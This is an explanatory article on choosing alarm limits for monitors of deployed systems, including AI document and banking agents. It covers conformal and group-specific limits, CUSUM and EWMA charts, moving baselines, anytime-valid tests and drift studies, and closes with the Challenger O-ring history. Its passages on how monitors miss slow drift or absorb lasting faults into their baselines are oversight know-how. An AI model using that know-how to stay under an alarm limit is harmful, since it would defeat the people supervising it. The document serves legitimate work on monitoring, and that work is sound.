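Exchangeability fails whenever the normal scores change, so conformal limits go out of date too. Martinez Gil and colleagues deal with this by giving each past score a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, so that the scores most like the present count most. With $W$ for the sum of the weights, the false alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{W+1}\, d_i$$

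$d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores would change if the new score and the $i$-th one swapped places. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 if the scores are exchangeable. Low weights on outdated scores shrink the second term.

But low weights also reduce the effective number of calibration cases, and the smallest possible $p$ becomes $1/(W+1)$, where $W$ is the sum of the weights. Suppose each session's weight is 1% lower than that of the session after it. The weights then add up to no more than about 100, however long the history is, so $p$ can't fall below about 0.0099. The company would have to accept about 100 false alarms a day from its 10,000 sessions or get no alarms at all. A false alarm rate of 0.001 would require weights that shrink by no more than 0.1% per session, and the limit would then adapt about ten times more slowly.

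Martinez Gil and colleagues learn the weights from data instead of fixing them in advance. Their method takes the errors of a pretrained forecasting model and searches for weights that would have spread past p-values evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data. The lowest false alarm rate the user wants sets the minimum $W$. On a signal with a regular cycle, the method learned to give more weight to errors from similar points in earlier cycles. They report strong performance on synthetic and real data. An operator rarely knows the $d_i$, so she can use the bound to understand what goes wrong when data change, but not to calculate a number she can rely on. If a fault lasts, its scores join the calibration data and it gradually stops looking unusual, which makes slow drift a particular problem for any limit that adapts.

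*Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal prediction in an attack detector for industrial control systems, because frequent false alarms and changing baselines have kept such detectors out of real plants.

When the changes are predictable, the limit can follow a schedule. A robot's risk score may be higher while it grips a cup than while it moves an empty arm, even if everything is going well. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, therefore let the limit vary over the task. They score successful runs that they kept out of training, then calculate a separate limit for each time step, for each point of relative progress, or for each of several stages. Their monitor has two scores, one for the current camera image and one for the predicted result of the robot's next actions, and it raises an alarm if either reaches its limit.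 (With two limits at a false alarm rate of $\alpha$ each, the combined rate can be as high as $2\alpha$.)

When 5% of successful runs exceed a limit at each step, the share that trigger an alarm at some point can be much higher. If runs had 100 steps and the scores at different steps were unrelated, more than 99% of successful runs would cross the limit at least once. Real scores change slowly from step to step, so the true figure is lower, but it can still be well above 5%. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues also try conformal bands, which treat a whole run as one calibration case and control the share of successful runs that cross the limit at any step.

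Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two robot-control models doing simulated household tasks, and averaged the results over target false alarm rates from 5% to 25%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs the monitor caught and the share of successful runs it didn't flag, was 0.77 for OpenVLA, which failed on 46% of its runs, and 0.87 for π0, which failed on about 20%. In OpenVLA's failed runs, the first alarm came on average a third of the way through, counting a missed failure as an alarm at the end. These figures are for the whole monitor, so they don't show how much the moving limits contributed. The limits needed no examples of failure, but they trained the scores on both failed and successful runs.

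### Groups with different normal scores

A single limit can have the right false alarm rate overall and still be wrong for almost every session. Suppose 80% of the document agent's sessions are printed invoices, whose scores average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The other 20% are handwritten contracts, whose scores average 20 with a standard deviation of 4. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the 95th percentile of all sessions is 22.7. On a normal day, a quarter of the handwritten contracts exceed that limit and practically no invoices do. If a fault then raises the average invoice score to 20 without changing the standard deviation, only about 9% of the faulty invoice sessions trigger an alarm. A separate limit for invoices, set at their own 95th percentile of 13.3, would flag nearly all of them.

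Germano and Campelo trained an autoencoder on GPS records of 22,605 bus trips in Niterói in March 2026 and used its reconstruction error as the anomaly score. On Sunday 22 March, most of the GPS data went missing. The buses sent about 66,000 location records, compared with about half a million on each of the other two Sundays. Germano and Campelo then applied four kinds of limit to the same scores.

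| Alarm limit | Trips flagged overall | Trips flagged on 22 March |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of all trips | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Mean plus 1.645 standard deviations | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| The same, after rescaling scores within each hour of the day | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| The same, after rescaling scores within each bus line | 6.1% | 29.3% |

With the pooled percentile, the worst day of the month looked almost like any other. Some bus lines are harder for the autoencoder to reconstruct, so their trips accounted for most of the alarms every day. Rescaling compares each trip with the usual scores on its own line. This raised the number of trips flagged on 22 March from about 60 to about 306 out of 1,045, while the overall rate hardly changed. Part of that increase came from replacing the percentile with a standard-deviation limit, but that change alone raised the share of trips flagged that day to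 only 10.3% (second row of the table). Rescaling helped more than any of the changes Germano and Campelo tried making to the model.

The result is a good reason to check the false alarm rate in every large subgroup before changing the model. If one customer's documents cause most of the alarms in an ordinary week, the alarms probably reflect what is normal for that customer. The study doesn't show that limits for each line detect real disruptions, because 22 March was a GPS data failure and nobody had labeled any service disruptions.

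Splitting the data also has drawbacks. A conformal alarm at 0.001 needs 999 calibration cases in each group, but 22,605 trips divided among more than 40 bus lines average fewer than 566 per line. Malacarne and colleagues can set a limit for each counter on each machine partly because the exponential rule needs only a mean. A group's own baseline can also make a long-standing problem look normal. One line in Niterói, 55A, ran late on 48.8% of its trips. If the bus company calibrated a lateness limit on each line's own history, 55A could keep running late about half the time without triggering an alarm. A pooled limit is better for finding groups that are always bad, though separate limits are better for detecting a change within a group.

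### Two limits and the band between them

Choosing one limit is hard partly because it has to serve for every response. Pausing the document agent is disruptive, while reading a few of its sessions takes little effort. Under the decision rule, the required likelihood ratio is proportional to the harm from a false alarm, so if a mistaken response does a twentieth as much harm, the required ratio is only a twentieth as large. That suggests a lower warning limit that prompts someone to investigate and a higher action limit that triggers an intervention. If normal days follow a bell curve, a warning limit of 16 on the agent's daily mean would cause a false alarm about once in six weeks, and an action limit of 18 about once in two years.

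In *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) use two limits on heat-camera images of solar towers. Their program labels an image normal below the lower limit and anomalous above the upper one. Between the limits, it abstains and leaves the decision to an expert. To choose the limits, they test many pairs on labeled images and keep only those for which the data show, after correcting for the number of pairs tested, that the false alarm rate is at most 10%. The method guarantees this with 90% probability. If no pair passes, the program abstains on every image.

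Among the pairs that pass, they choose the one with the smallest sum of three shares: anomalies missed, normal images wrongly flagged, and images sent to experts. If 100 of 100,000 images show an anomaly, missing one anomaly adds one percentage point to the sum, the same as sending 1,000 images to experts. That weighting may or may not suit a given plant.

Estievenart and colleagues ran the method on five months of data from one plant and six from another. The false alarm rate stayed under control and the program seldom abstained. But the cameras take a picture every one to five minutes, so a false alarm rate of 10% could mean 12 to 60 false alarms in a ten-hour day. The researchers also needed some labeled anomalies to choose the two limits. A company with only normal data can set two limits with different false alarm rates, but it can't tell how low a fault might score, so it has no basis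 for calling everything below the lower limit safe.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes two alarm levels for AI agents in banks. A language model turns each agent's reasoning into lists of numbers, and the metric is the distance between the average of the recent lists and the average from an approved baseline. Baseline data are used to set a limit $\delta$, with a false alarm rate of 5% for the most critical agents. Between $\delta$ and $1.5\delta$, the agent gets a soft flag, and a person reads a sample of its recent reasoning. Above $1.5\delta$, or if a soft flag lasts longer than a set number of days, the agent gets a hard flag, and the bank takes it offline along with every agent that depends on its output.

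The idea is sensible, but the simulation doesn't test it. It used artificial data for 17 agents and gave 7 of them a large shift. All 7 got hard flags, with distances of 3.3 to 8.3 times $\delta$, and the 10 normal agents stayed below $\delta$. No agent landed in the soft band, so a single limit anywhere between $\delta$ and $3.3\delta$ would have separated the two groups equally well. Unlike $\delta$, the factor of 1.5 has no stated false alarm rate. The rule about lasting soft flags could also produce false alarms, because the recent average covers an agent's last 100 runs. If the agent does only ten runs a day, one strange day stays in the average for ten days and can keep a false flag active.

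The simulation does illustrate another mistake, a common shortcut that sets the limit by splitting the 500 baseline runs in half and measuring how far apart the halves are. In live use, the program would compare all 500 baseline runs with the latest 100. Averages of 250 runs are steadier than an average of 100, so the halves are closer together than the baseline and the latest runs would normally be. This limit flagged about 90% of normal critical agents, when the target was 5%. Whoever calibrates a limit has to calculate the metric exactly as the live system does, with the same sample sizes.

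### Harmless alarms and silent failures

The limits in this section that use only normal data control how often normal cases trigger an alarm, if their assumptions hold. They don't show that a score above the limit is dangerous, because that requires knowing where harm begins. Safety engineers start from that point when they set a limit.

The mobile operator's monitor once raised a cluster of alarms about rejected messages after engineers changed a setting to reduce the load on the network. The rejections were intended, so the engineers only recorded the new baseline. Germano and Campelo misread a cluster of anomalies in the first version of their bus study. The 20 most anomalous trips all came from one 90-minute window on 23 March, which they took for a citywide disruption. The scores were high because it had been raining heavily. Rainfall was one of the autoencoder's inputs, and rain that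 heavy was rare in its training data. When they retrained it without rainfall, none of those trips remained in the top 20.

A correct false alarm rate also does not show that failures will cross the limit. A detector that ignored its input and flagged 1% of sessions at random would have a false alarm rate of 1% but would catch only 1% of faults. Real detectors can perform almost as poorly. LogpZO, a method that Liu and colleagues compared with their own, looks for departures from successful runs. It had a balanced accuracy of 0.86 on π0 but only 0.53 on OpenVLA, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In Niterói, the GPS data were also degraded on 28 March, but the typical score that day was below that of normal days, so a lower limit would have flagged the normal days first.

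To find out whether a limit catches failures, the company needs some failures to test it on. It could cause them on purpose, for instance by running a copy of the document agent that swaps the amounts on two invoices or has lost access to one of its tools. If 20 such faults all cross the limit, the company can be 95% confident that at least 86% of faults of the same kind would cross it too. That figure does not apply to kinds of fault that nobody thought of trying.

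## How is slow drift caught?

A limit of 18 on the document agent's daily mean applies to each day separately, so it can miss slow drift, which produces runs of slightly high readings. If the mean alternated between 14 and 15 for ten days, no reading would reach the limit, and each would look only slightly unusual. Together they would be strong evidence that something had changed. The average of ten healthy days has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an average of 14.5 or more would occur by chance in about one in 25,000 ten-day periods.

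### Charts that remember earlier readings

Manufacturers have the same problem when a machine slowly goes out of adjustment. Their basic tool is the Shewhart chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s. It plots every reading and signals when one is more than three standard deviations from the baseline mean. The document agent's limit of 18 is the upper limit on such a chart.

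Two later charts carry information over from one reading to the next. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) mixes each new reading $x_t$ with the previous average:

$$z_t = \lambda x_t + (1-\lambda) z_{t-1}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, today's reading has a weight of 20%, yesterday's 16% and the one before that 12.8%. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so the limit can be far closer to the baseline. After a few weeks, the limit settles at $\mu + L\sigma\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)}$, where $L$ replaces the "three" in three standard deviations. With $L = 2.938$, the document agent's limit would be 13.96.

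The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up the amounts by which readings exceed the baseline mean, after subtracting a small allowance $k$ from each:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

The sum starts at 0 and can't go below it, and the CUSUM chart signals when the sum reaches a limit $h$. Operators usually set $k$ to half the shift they want to detect. Healthy readings are usually below $\mu + k$, so the sum keeps falling back to 0. With $k = 1$ and $h = 10$, the alternating 14s and 15s add 1 and 2 in turn, and the chart signals on the seventh day.

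An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares Shewhart, EWMA and CUSUM charts on the same 15 random readings. The readings have a standard deviation of 5, and their mean jumps from 50 to 56.5 after the seventh. No reading falls outside the Shewhart chart's limits of 35 and 65, but the EWMA chart signals at the tenth reading and the CUSUM chart at the twelfth.

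The result of one example could be luck, so engineers compare charts by average run length, the mean number of readings until a chart signals. This should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. The same chapter gives these average run lengths for a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, both in standard deviations, and for an EWMA with the settings above. All three charts detect shifts in both directions.

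| Lasting shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Shewhart | EWMA | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after about 10 readings, compared with 44 for the Shewhart chart, and it also gives fewer false alarms. The statistics software company JMP publishes nearly identical numbers. Shewhart charts detect very large shifts slightly faster, so many engineers run one alongside a CUSUM and accept the extra false alarms.

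Individual runs vary widely around these averages. A Shewhart chart that gives a false alarm every 370 readings on average has an even chance of giving one within the first 257.

The figures also assume that readings are independent, follow a bell curve and have a known mean and standard deviation. Errors in the baseline affect a CUSUM more than a Shewhart chart, because the CUSUM adds the same error to its running total every day. In JMP's table, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation shortens the CUSUM's average run length from 465 to 139, but the Shewhart chart's only from 370 to 281. A baseline mean that is too low by the same amount has the same effect. For the document agent, that amount is 0.5, and about one in twelve 30-day baselines would be too low by at least that much.

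*KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness monitoring for clinical risk models, found how uneven the results can be. It applied a CUSUM to 48 runs with artificial drift, 16 for each of three random seeds. With a limit of six standard deviations, all 27 false alarms came from 5 runs with one seed, while 7 of the 8 missed drifts came from runs with another. Raising the limit to eight removed the false alarms, but a degraded model would then go on scoring patients for longer before anyone knew. (Other researchers have tried CUSUM charts on clinical AI too, as *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* notes.)

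### A rise of 0.1 a day

The run lengths in the table apply to sudden, lasting shifts. The document agent's mean score could instead rise by 0.1 a day from its baseline of 12, for example, if customers gradually switch to a new invoice layout that the agent reads badly.

Without noise, the mean reaches the fixed limit of 18 on day 60. A CUSUM with $k = 1$ and $h = 10$ (the table's settings in the agent's own units) stays at 0 for the first ten days because the rise is no larger than the allowance $k$. It then adds 0.1 on day 11, 0.2 on day 12, and so on, reaching 9.1 on day 23 and 10.5 on day 24, when it passes $h$ and signals. The mean that day is only 14.4. The EWMA would also signal on day 24.

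Real scores are noisy, which narrows the gap because one high day can cross 18 long before the average does. If the daily means vary around the rising line with a standard deviation of 2, the limit on single readings goes off after about 31 days on average and the CUSUM after about 20. That is still 11 fewer days of badly read invoices. The CUSUM would also give fewer false alarms on a healthy agent, about one every two and a half years compared with one every two years for the limit of 18.

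The CUSUM also helps staff estimate roughly when the change became noticeable. The sum last stood at 0 on day 10, so it was probably around then, and staff can look for what happened in the weeks before. After fixing the problem, they can restart the sum at $h/2$ instead of 0 in case the fix didn't work. According to the textbook chapter, this shortens the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 readings to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 readings to 430.

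### What a moving baseline hides

All of this depends on comparing the score with a fixed baseline. Many monitoring tools instead recompute the baseline from recent data. If the document agent's baseline is the average of the previous 30 days, it rises along with the score. Those days are 15.5 days old on average, so if the score rises by 0.1 a day, the baseline stays 1.55 below it.

An alarm set at three standard deviations goes off only when a reading is 6 above the baseline, and the drift alone never raises a reading more than 1.55 above it. After a year the mean score would be 48.5, four times its original value, and the chart would look much as it did after the first month. Noise would push a reading over the limit about once every ten weeks. But the next day's reading would usually be back below it, so staff could easily mistake each alarm for a false one.

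With the moving baseline, switching to a CUSUM helps only if the drift is fast enough. A CUSUM with the same settings would signal on day 37, compared with day 24 for a fixed baseline. If the score rose by 0.06 a day, the gap would level off at 0.93, below the allowance of 1, so without noise the sum would stay at 0. At that rate, a CUSUM with a fixed baseline would signal on day 35.

A moving baseline measures how fast the score has changed recently, so it can't show how far the agent has drifted since someone last checked that it worked.

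A baseline that adjusts to recent data is still useful when normal behavior varies. Traffic on a business service peaks on weekday mornings, so a single fixed limit would either go off every Monday or miss a real surge on Sunday night. New Relic's *Anomaly detection*, the documentation of a widely used monitoring product, describes a baseline built from one to four weeks of history, with more weight on recent data. It recommends this kind of baseline for metrics with daily or weekly cycles and for systems whose normal behavior changes as they grow. It recommends fixed thresholds for hard capacity limits, promised response times and failures that always matter.

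Dynatrace's *Best practices for avoiding overalerting* (2026), a guide for a competing product, goes further and recommends a continuously adapting threshold for metrics with "gradual drift", such as response times across many services. That makes sense if the drift is harmless. But if an error rate drifts upward, the threshold will rise with it and allow more errors before an alert. The guide notes that a static threshold carries no risk of the baseline drifting past the limit.

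The company can account for seasonal changes with a fixed baseline by comparing each month-end with the month-ends in a baseline period that it has checked. When it changes the agent on purpose, it can check that the agent is working properly and collect a new baseline. It should keep the old baseline on file, because several small approved changes can add up to a large one.

A team that wants an adaptive limit to catch sudden jumps can also put a fixed limit on the baseline itself. The average of 30 independent daily means has a standard deviation of about 0.37, so a limit three standard deviations above 12 is 13.1. With the rise of 0.1 a day and no noise, the latest 30-day average would cross that limit on day 26.

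### Testing the same metric every day

Drift statistics bring a further problem. A test with a false alarm rate of 5% sounds strict, but an operator who runs it every day gets a new 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $t$ tests is

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^t$$

For 30 days this is 79%, and for a year it is practically 100%.

Some popular drift statistics don't even have a fixed false alarm rate to begin with. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift. One of the detectors was the population stability index (PSI), which sorts baseline values into bins and compares the share $p_i$ of the baseline in each bin with the new batch's share $q_i$:

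$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (q_i - p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

With the usual industry limit of 0.2, PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than 2 with batches of 200. This is roughly as expected, since with ten bins and 50 records, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18 for a single feature.

Singh also tested the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Singh claims that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables list the same number with and without it. In theory, the correction works when the number of tests is fixed, but monitoring that continues indefinitely has no final number to divide by.

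### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Anytime-valid tests limit the probability of *ever* giving a false alarm. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler betting that the system has got worse.

Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of 10% and has staff check the agent's documents one by one. The gambler starts with $1. Every wrong document doubles her money, and every correct one costs her a ninth of it. If exactly 10% of documents are wrong, she breaks even on average, because $0.1 \times 2 + 0.9 \times 8/9 = 1$. If fewer are wrong, she loses on average. In either case, her chance of ever reaching $1/\delta$ dollars is at most $\delta$, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The company can therefore raise an alarm when she reaches $20 and keep the probability of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life to 5% or less.

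The gambler's money is an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and, if the system hasn't got worse, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when she stops. The best bet size depends on how bad the drift is, which nobody knows beforehand. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a Python library for evaluating AI systems, therefore averages over many gamblers who bet different amounts.

The drawback is that detection can be slow. If 20% of documents were wrong from the start, the gambler would need roughly 75 documents to reach $20. But if the agent had first processed 1,000 documents at the tolerated error rate of 10%, the gambler would have lost nearly all her money and would then need about 900 documents at a 20% error rate to reach $20.

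A CUSUM avoids this delay. For bell-curve scores, it is the logarithm of the gambler's money from the same kind of bet (up to a constant factor). Its floor at 0 amounts to topping her up to $1 whenever she has less, so old losses can't delay an alarm. But the top-ups break the guarantee, so a CUSUM on a healthy system will eventually give a false alarm.

In a conformal test martingale, the gambler bets on conformal p-values, the rank-based numbers that can set a limit without failure data. If sessions are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and she can bet that low ones will become more common. One fair bet multiplies her money by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 1 halves it. The method needs no labels, but it does require exchangeability, so her money can also grow because of a seasonal cycle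 or a change in the documents that causes no errors.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should ignore such harmless changes and test directly for an increase in errors. Its method needs true labels, although they may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels required by having a second model label the remaining data.

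For example, a language model might judge 1,000 of the agent's documents and find errors in 8%. Staff check another 50 and find errors in 10%, while the model finds errors in only 6% of the same 50. The model seems to miss some errors, so the estimate becomes 8% + (10% − 6%) = 12%. A poor labeling model makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

Zhang and colleagues then average the estimates since deployment and calculate a lower bound $L_t$ for the true average, valid at all times at once. They also calculate an upper bound $U_0$ for the error rate under normal conditions. The alarm rule is

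$$L_t > U_0 + \epsilon_{\text{tol}}$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase that the operator will tolerate. If each bound fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, the chance of ever giving a false alarm is at most 5%. The guarantee assumes nothing about how the data change. It does require a loss with known bounds, independent samples, and some true labels in every period from the same population as the unlabeled data. If staff check only the documents that look suspicious, it doesn't hold.

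GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an AI assistant that hallucinates in 28% of conversations, where the operator's limit is 30%. Each week a language model judges 100 conversations and people check 20 of them. Without drift, running a new test every week gave four false alarms in 50 weeks, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none.

In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The monitor signaled in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. Part of this delay comes from averaging over the whole history, since the true average since launch didn't pass 30% until week 25. GLIDE suggests averaging only recent batches to speed up detection. The monitor's setting was also lenient, allowing a 30% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and a stricter one would have taken longer. Twenty weeks is probably too long for a customer-facing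 assistant, so an operator who can tolerate an occasional false alarm may do better with a CUSUM on the checked error rate.

### How often detected drift means worse performance

Detected drift may or may not come with worse performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested isolation forests for fraud detection on four successive periods, and all of them got steadily worse. The model that was never retrained started with a low F1 score of 0.27, which fell to 0.20 by the last period. The largest drop came between the second and third periods, when the fraud rate fell from 3.49% to 3.13%. Rarer fraud lowers F1 by itself, so it may explain part of that drop. Retraining helped but didn't stop the decline.

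A hospital study ties detected shifts more directly to worse performance. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, used records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to simulate deploying a model that predicts deaths in hospital. Their detector compares the model's outputs on old and new patients, so it needs no labels. The shifts it found, including changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, coincided with lower accuracy overall and in several patient groups. When two hospitals upgraded a third blood test, the detector found no shift.

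The researchers chose situations they thought might be harmful, so their results don't show that a typical drift alarm in a hospital is right. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a harmless case from everyday use at Clalit Health Services, which uses a model to choose chronic patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023 its monitor detected a shift in one blood test, and investigators traced it to a new testing kit that laboratories had introduced in March. The test had too little weight in the model for the shift to matter much. The alarm was still useful, because the same change in a more important input could have distorted the predictions.

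Performance can also fall without reliably triggering a drift alarm. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested a classifier that predicted whether a person gets treatment. It simulated concept drift by gradually weakening the link between that outcome and one input, whether a condition interferes with the person's work. The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell substantially, but three kinds of drift monitor that used only the data gave no reliable alarm.

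Even detectors built to find drops in performance differ widely in how much drift they miss and how many false alarms they give. *Performance Drift Detection in Machine Learning as a Service (MLaaS)* (2026) reports a comparison on data from a human activity recognition task. One detector missed only 2% of the drift but gave 1,650 false alarms, while another gave 30 false alarms but missed 96% of the drift.

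Drift alone is weak evidence of harm, so automatic retraining or rollback is usually too strong a response. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes that if a detector finds drift but the model's performance hasn't fallen past a set limit, the system should alert a person and monitor accuracy more strictly for a fixed period. It should retrain the model only if performance then falls far enough and enough labels are available.

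## What do people do when a metric drifts and no limit is defined?

All of these monitoring methods require somebody to choose a limit. When nobody has, people often compare each new reading with the readings they have already accepted, so what they accept can drift along with the metric. One of the best-documented cases is NASA's acceptance of damage to rubber seals on the Space Shuttle in the years before January 28, 1986, when the shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch and all seven astronauts died.

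### The Challenger O-rings

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's two booster rockets in segments. Each joint between segments had two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, to hold in the hot gas. NASA usually recovered the boosters after a flight, so engineers could measure how deeply the gas had burned into the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected the gas to touch the rings. The design therefore implied a limit of zero, but the Commission's history of the joint mentions no depth of erosion at which flights had to stop.

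| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion in a field joint | No mention at the top-level review before the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Up to 0.050 inches in a field joint, and erosion in a nozzle joint | Accepted, because a calculation put the maximum at 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the primary ring in two field joints, and signs of heat on a secondary ring | Accepted as a risk |
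| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint, where the primary ring never sealed, and 0.032 inches on its secondary ring | A "launch constraint", which a manager then waived for six flights in a row |

(Field joints connect the segments of a booster, and nozzle joints connect the booster to its nozzle.)

After flight 41-B, Thiokol calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so the margin was about 5%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, later told the Commission that the margin was a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the worst erosion seen in a field joint, 0.053 inches, with a later test in which a ring sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Both calculations are roughly right, and with no stated limit, an engineer could choose either.

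The erosion on flight 51-B measured 0.171 inches, well above the calculated maximum, which Thiokol had by then lowered to 0.070. Before each flight, technicians tested the joints for leaks with pressurized air. The engineers concluded that at 100 pounds per square inch, the putty that shielded the rings had hidden a bad seal, so they raised the pressure to 200. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through those holes. Nozzle joints had shown damage on 12% of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds, 56% when it was 100, and 88% when it was 200. The presentation at the next top-level review gave the leak test as the cause but left out how far the erosion had exceeded the prediction.

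Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that NASA's criteria for flight had gone up as it saw more erosion. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that never sealed. He also said that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within "our experience base". Under a rule like that, the worst reading so far becomes the limit. For the document agent, the highest daily mean would typically be about 16 after 30 healthy days and about 18 after a year, even if nothing had changed. If the agent then got slowly worse, each new record would be only slightly higher than the last and would become the new limit once the staff accepted it. Unlike a moving 30-day baseline, this limit would never come down when scores fell.

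Whether a limit on erosion depth would have saved Challenger depends on the limit and which joints it covered. The shuttle was lost because a field joint failed, and the deepest erosion found in a field joint was 0.053 inches, on the program's second flight. A limit of 0.090 inches on field joints would never have set off an alarm. The same limit on all joints would have set one off in June 1985, when Thiokol took the 51-B nozzle joint apart, and a limit of zero would have done so in 1981. In the field joints, erosion didn't get deeper over the years, but damage became more frequent and soot began to get past the primary ring.

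NASA and Thiokol also overlooked a pattern in their own records. On the night before the launch, Thiokol engineers argued that the cold might keep the rings from sealing. The managers looked only at the flights with damage, whose temperatures ranged from 53 to 75 degrees Fahrenheit with no obvious pattern. The Commission included the flights without damage, and found damage on all four flights at 63 degrees or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66 or above. Challenger's joints were at 31 degrees. A likelihood ratio needs data from flights both with and without damage, and the managers left out the flights without it. The document agent's company has the opposite problem, because it lacks readings from known failures.

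### A limit that one manager could waive

NASA eventually imposed something like an alarm limit. In July 1985, after the 51-B damage was discovered, Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a launch constraint on all later flights. Mulloy then waived it for each flight. The Commission counted six consecutive waivers before Challenger's last flight, but found no record of a waiver, or even of a constraint, for that flight.

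The constraint set no limit on the depth of erosion, and people disagreed about what it required. Mulloy thought it meant presenting the latest damage at the review before each flight and checking that earlier analyses still held. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought a launch constraint stopped a launch until everyone agreed that the problem was under control, but he hadn't realized that there was a formal one. NASA's senior managers apparently didn't know about it either.

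In December 1985, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although the engineers were still looking for a solution. Asked why, Russell told the Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, someone at Marshall recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy said this was an error and the constraint still applied. But because the problem was listed as closed, nobody raised it as an open constraint at the review for Challenger's launch five days later.

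The constraint appeared on the report that tracked the nozzle joints but not on the one for the field joints. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out that NASA had relied on the same kind of analysis for both types of joint, so a failed prediction for one should have cast doubt on the other. Under Marshall's own definition, the field joints seem to have needed a constraint more than a year earlier. The definition covered every open problem with a critical part until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. The 1984 report on flight 41-B said instead that more erosion was possible but that the seal would hold.

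NASA had a firmer rule that critical systems must survive a single failure, but tests had shown that the secondary ring might not seal once the booster was under pressure. Headquarters waived the rule on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. The official who signed the waiver said people in the program had considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

So Challenger is weaker evidence for written limits than it first appears. NASA had rules that could have stopped the flights, and managers waived them or read them loosely. On the other hand, none of those rules named an amount of damage, which left a lot of room for argument. A manager can waive a numerical limit too, but he then has to explain why 0.171 is acceptable when the limit is 0.090. (Who may change or waive a limit is a matter for safety engineering.)

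### Why competent people kept approving flights

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, in which each survival made the next attempt seem safer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), agrees that NASA slid gradually into poor judgment but concludes that it was mistaken rather than knowingly gambling. She calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has followed, until it no longer looks like a departure.

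In *System Effects*, a later chapter, Vaughan describes how the evidence looked at the time. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. After flight 51-C, for example, Thiokol said in its briefing that the flight had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Later, damage was so frequent that it seemed to show the boosters were working as predicted.

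The schedule mattered too, but Vaughan notes that NASA always stopped flying to fix problems that were clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Pressure to launch prevailed when the evidence was ambiguous. Senior managers couldn't easily correct the engineers' judgment, because they depended on them for the analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Everyone knew about the damage, but the reports sent up the hierarchy made it look less serious.

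NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck it during launch. Foam had been breaking off for years, and engineers had come to accept it, even though NASA had begun to record all anomalies and analyze trends after the Challenger accident. Vaughan attributes the repetition partly to budget pressure and to safety offices that were still funded by the activities they oversaw.

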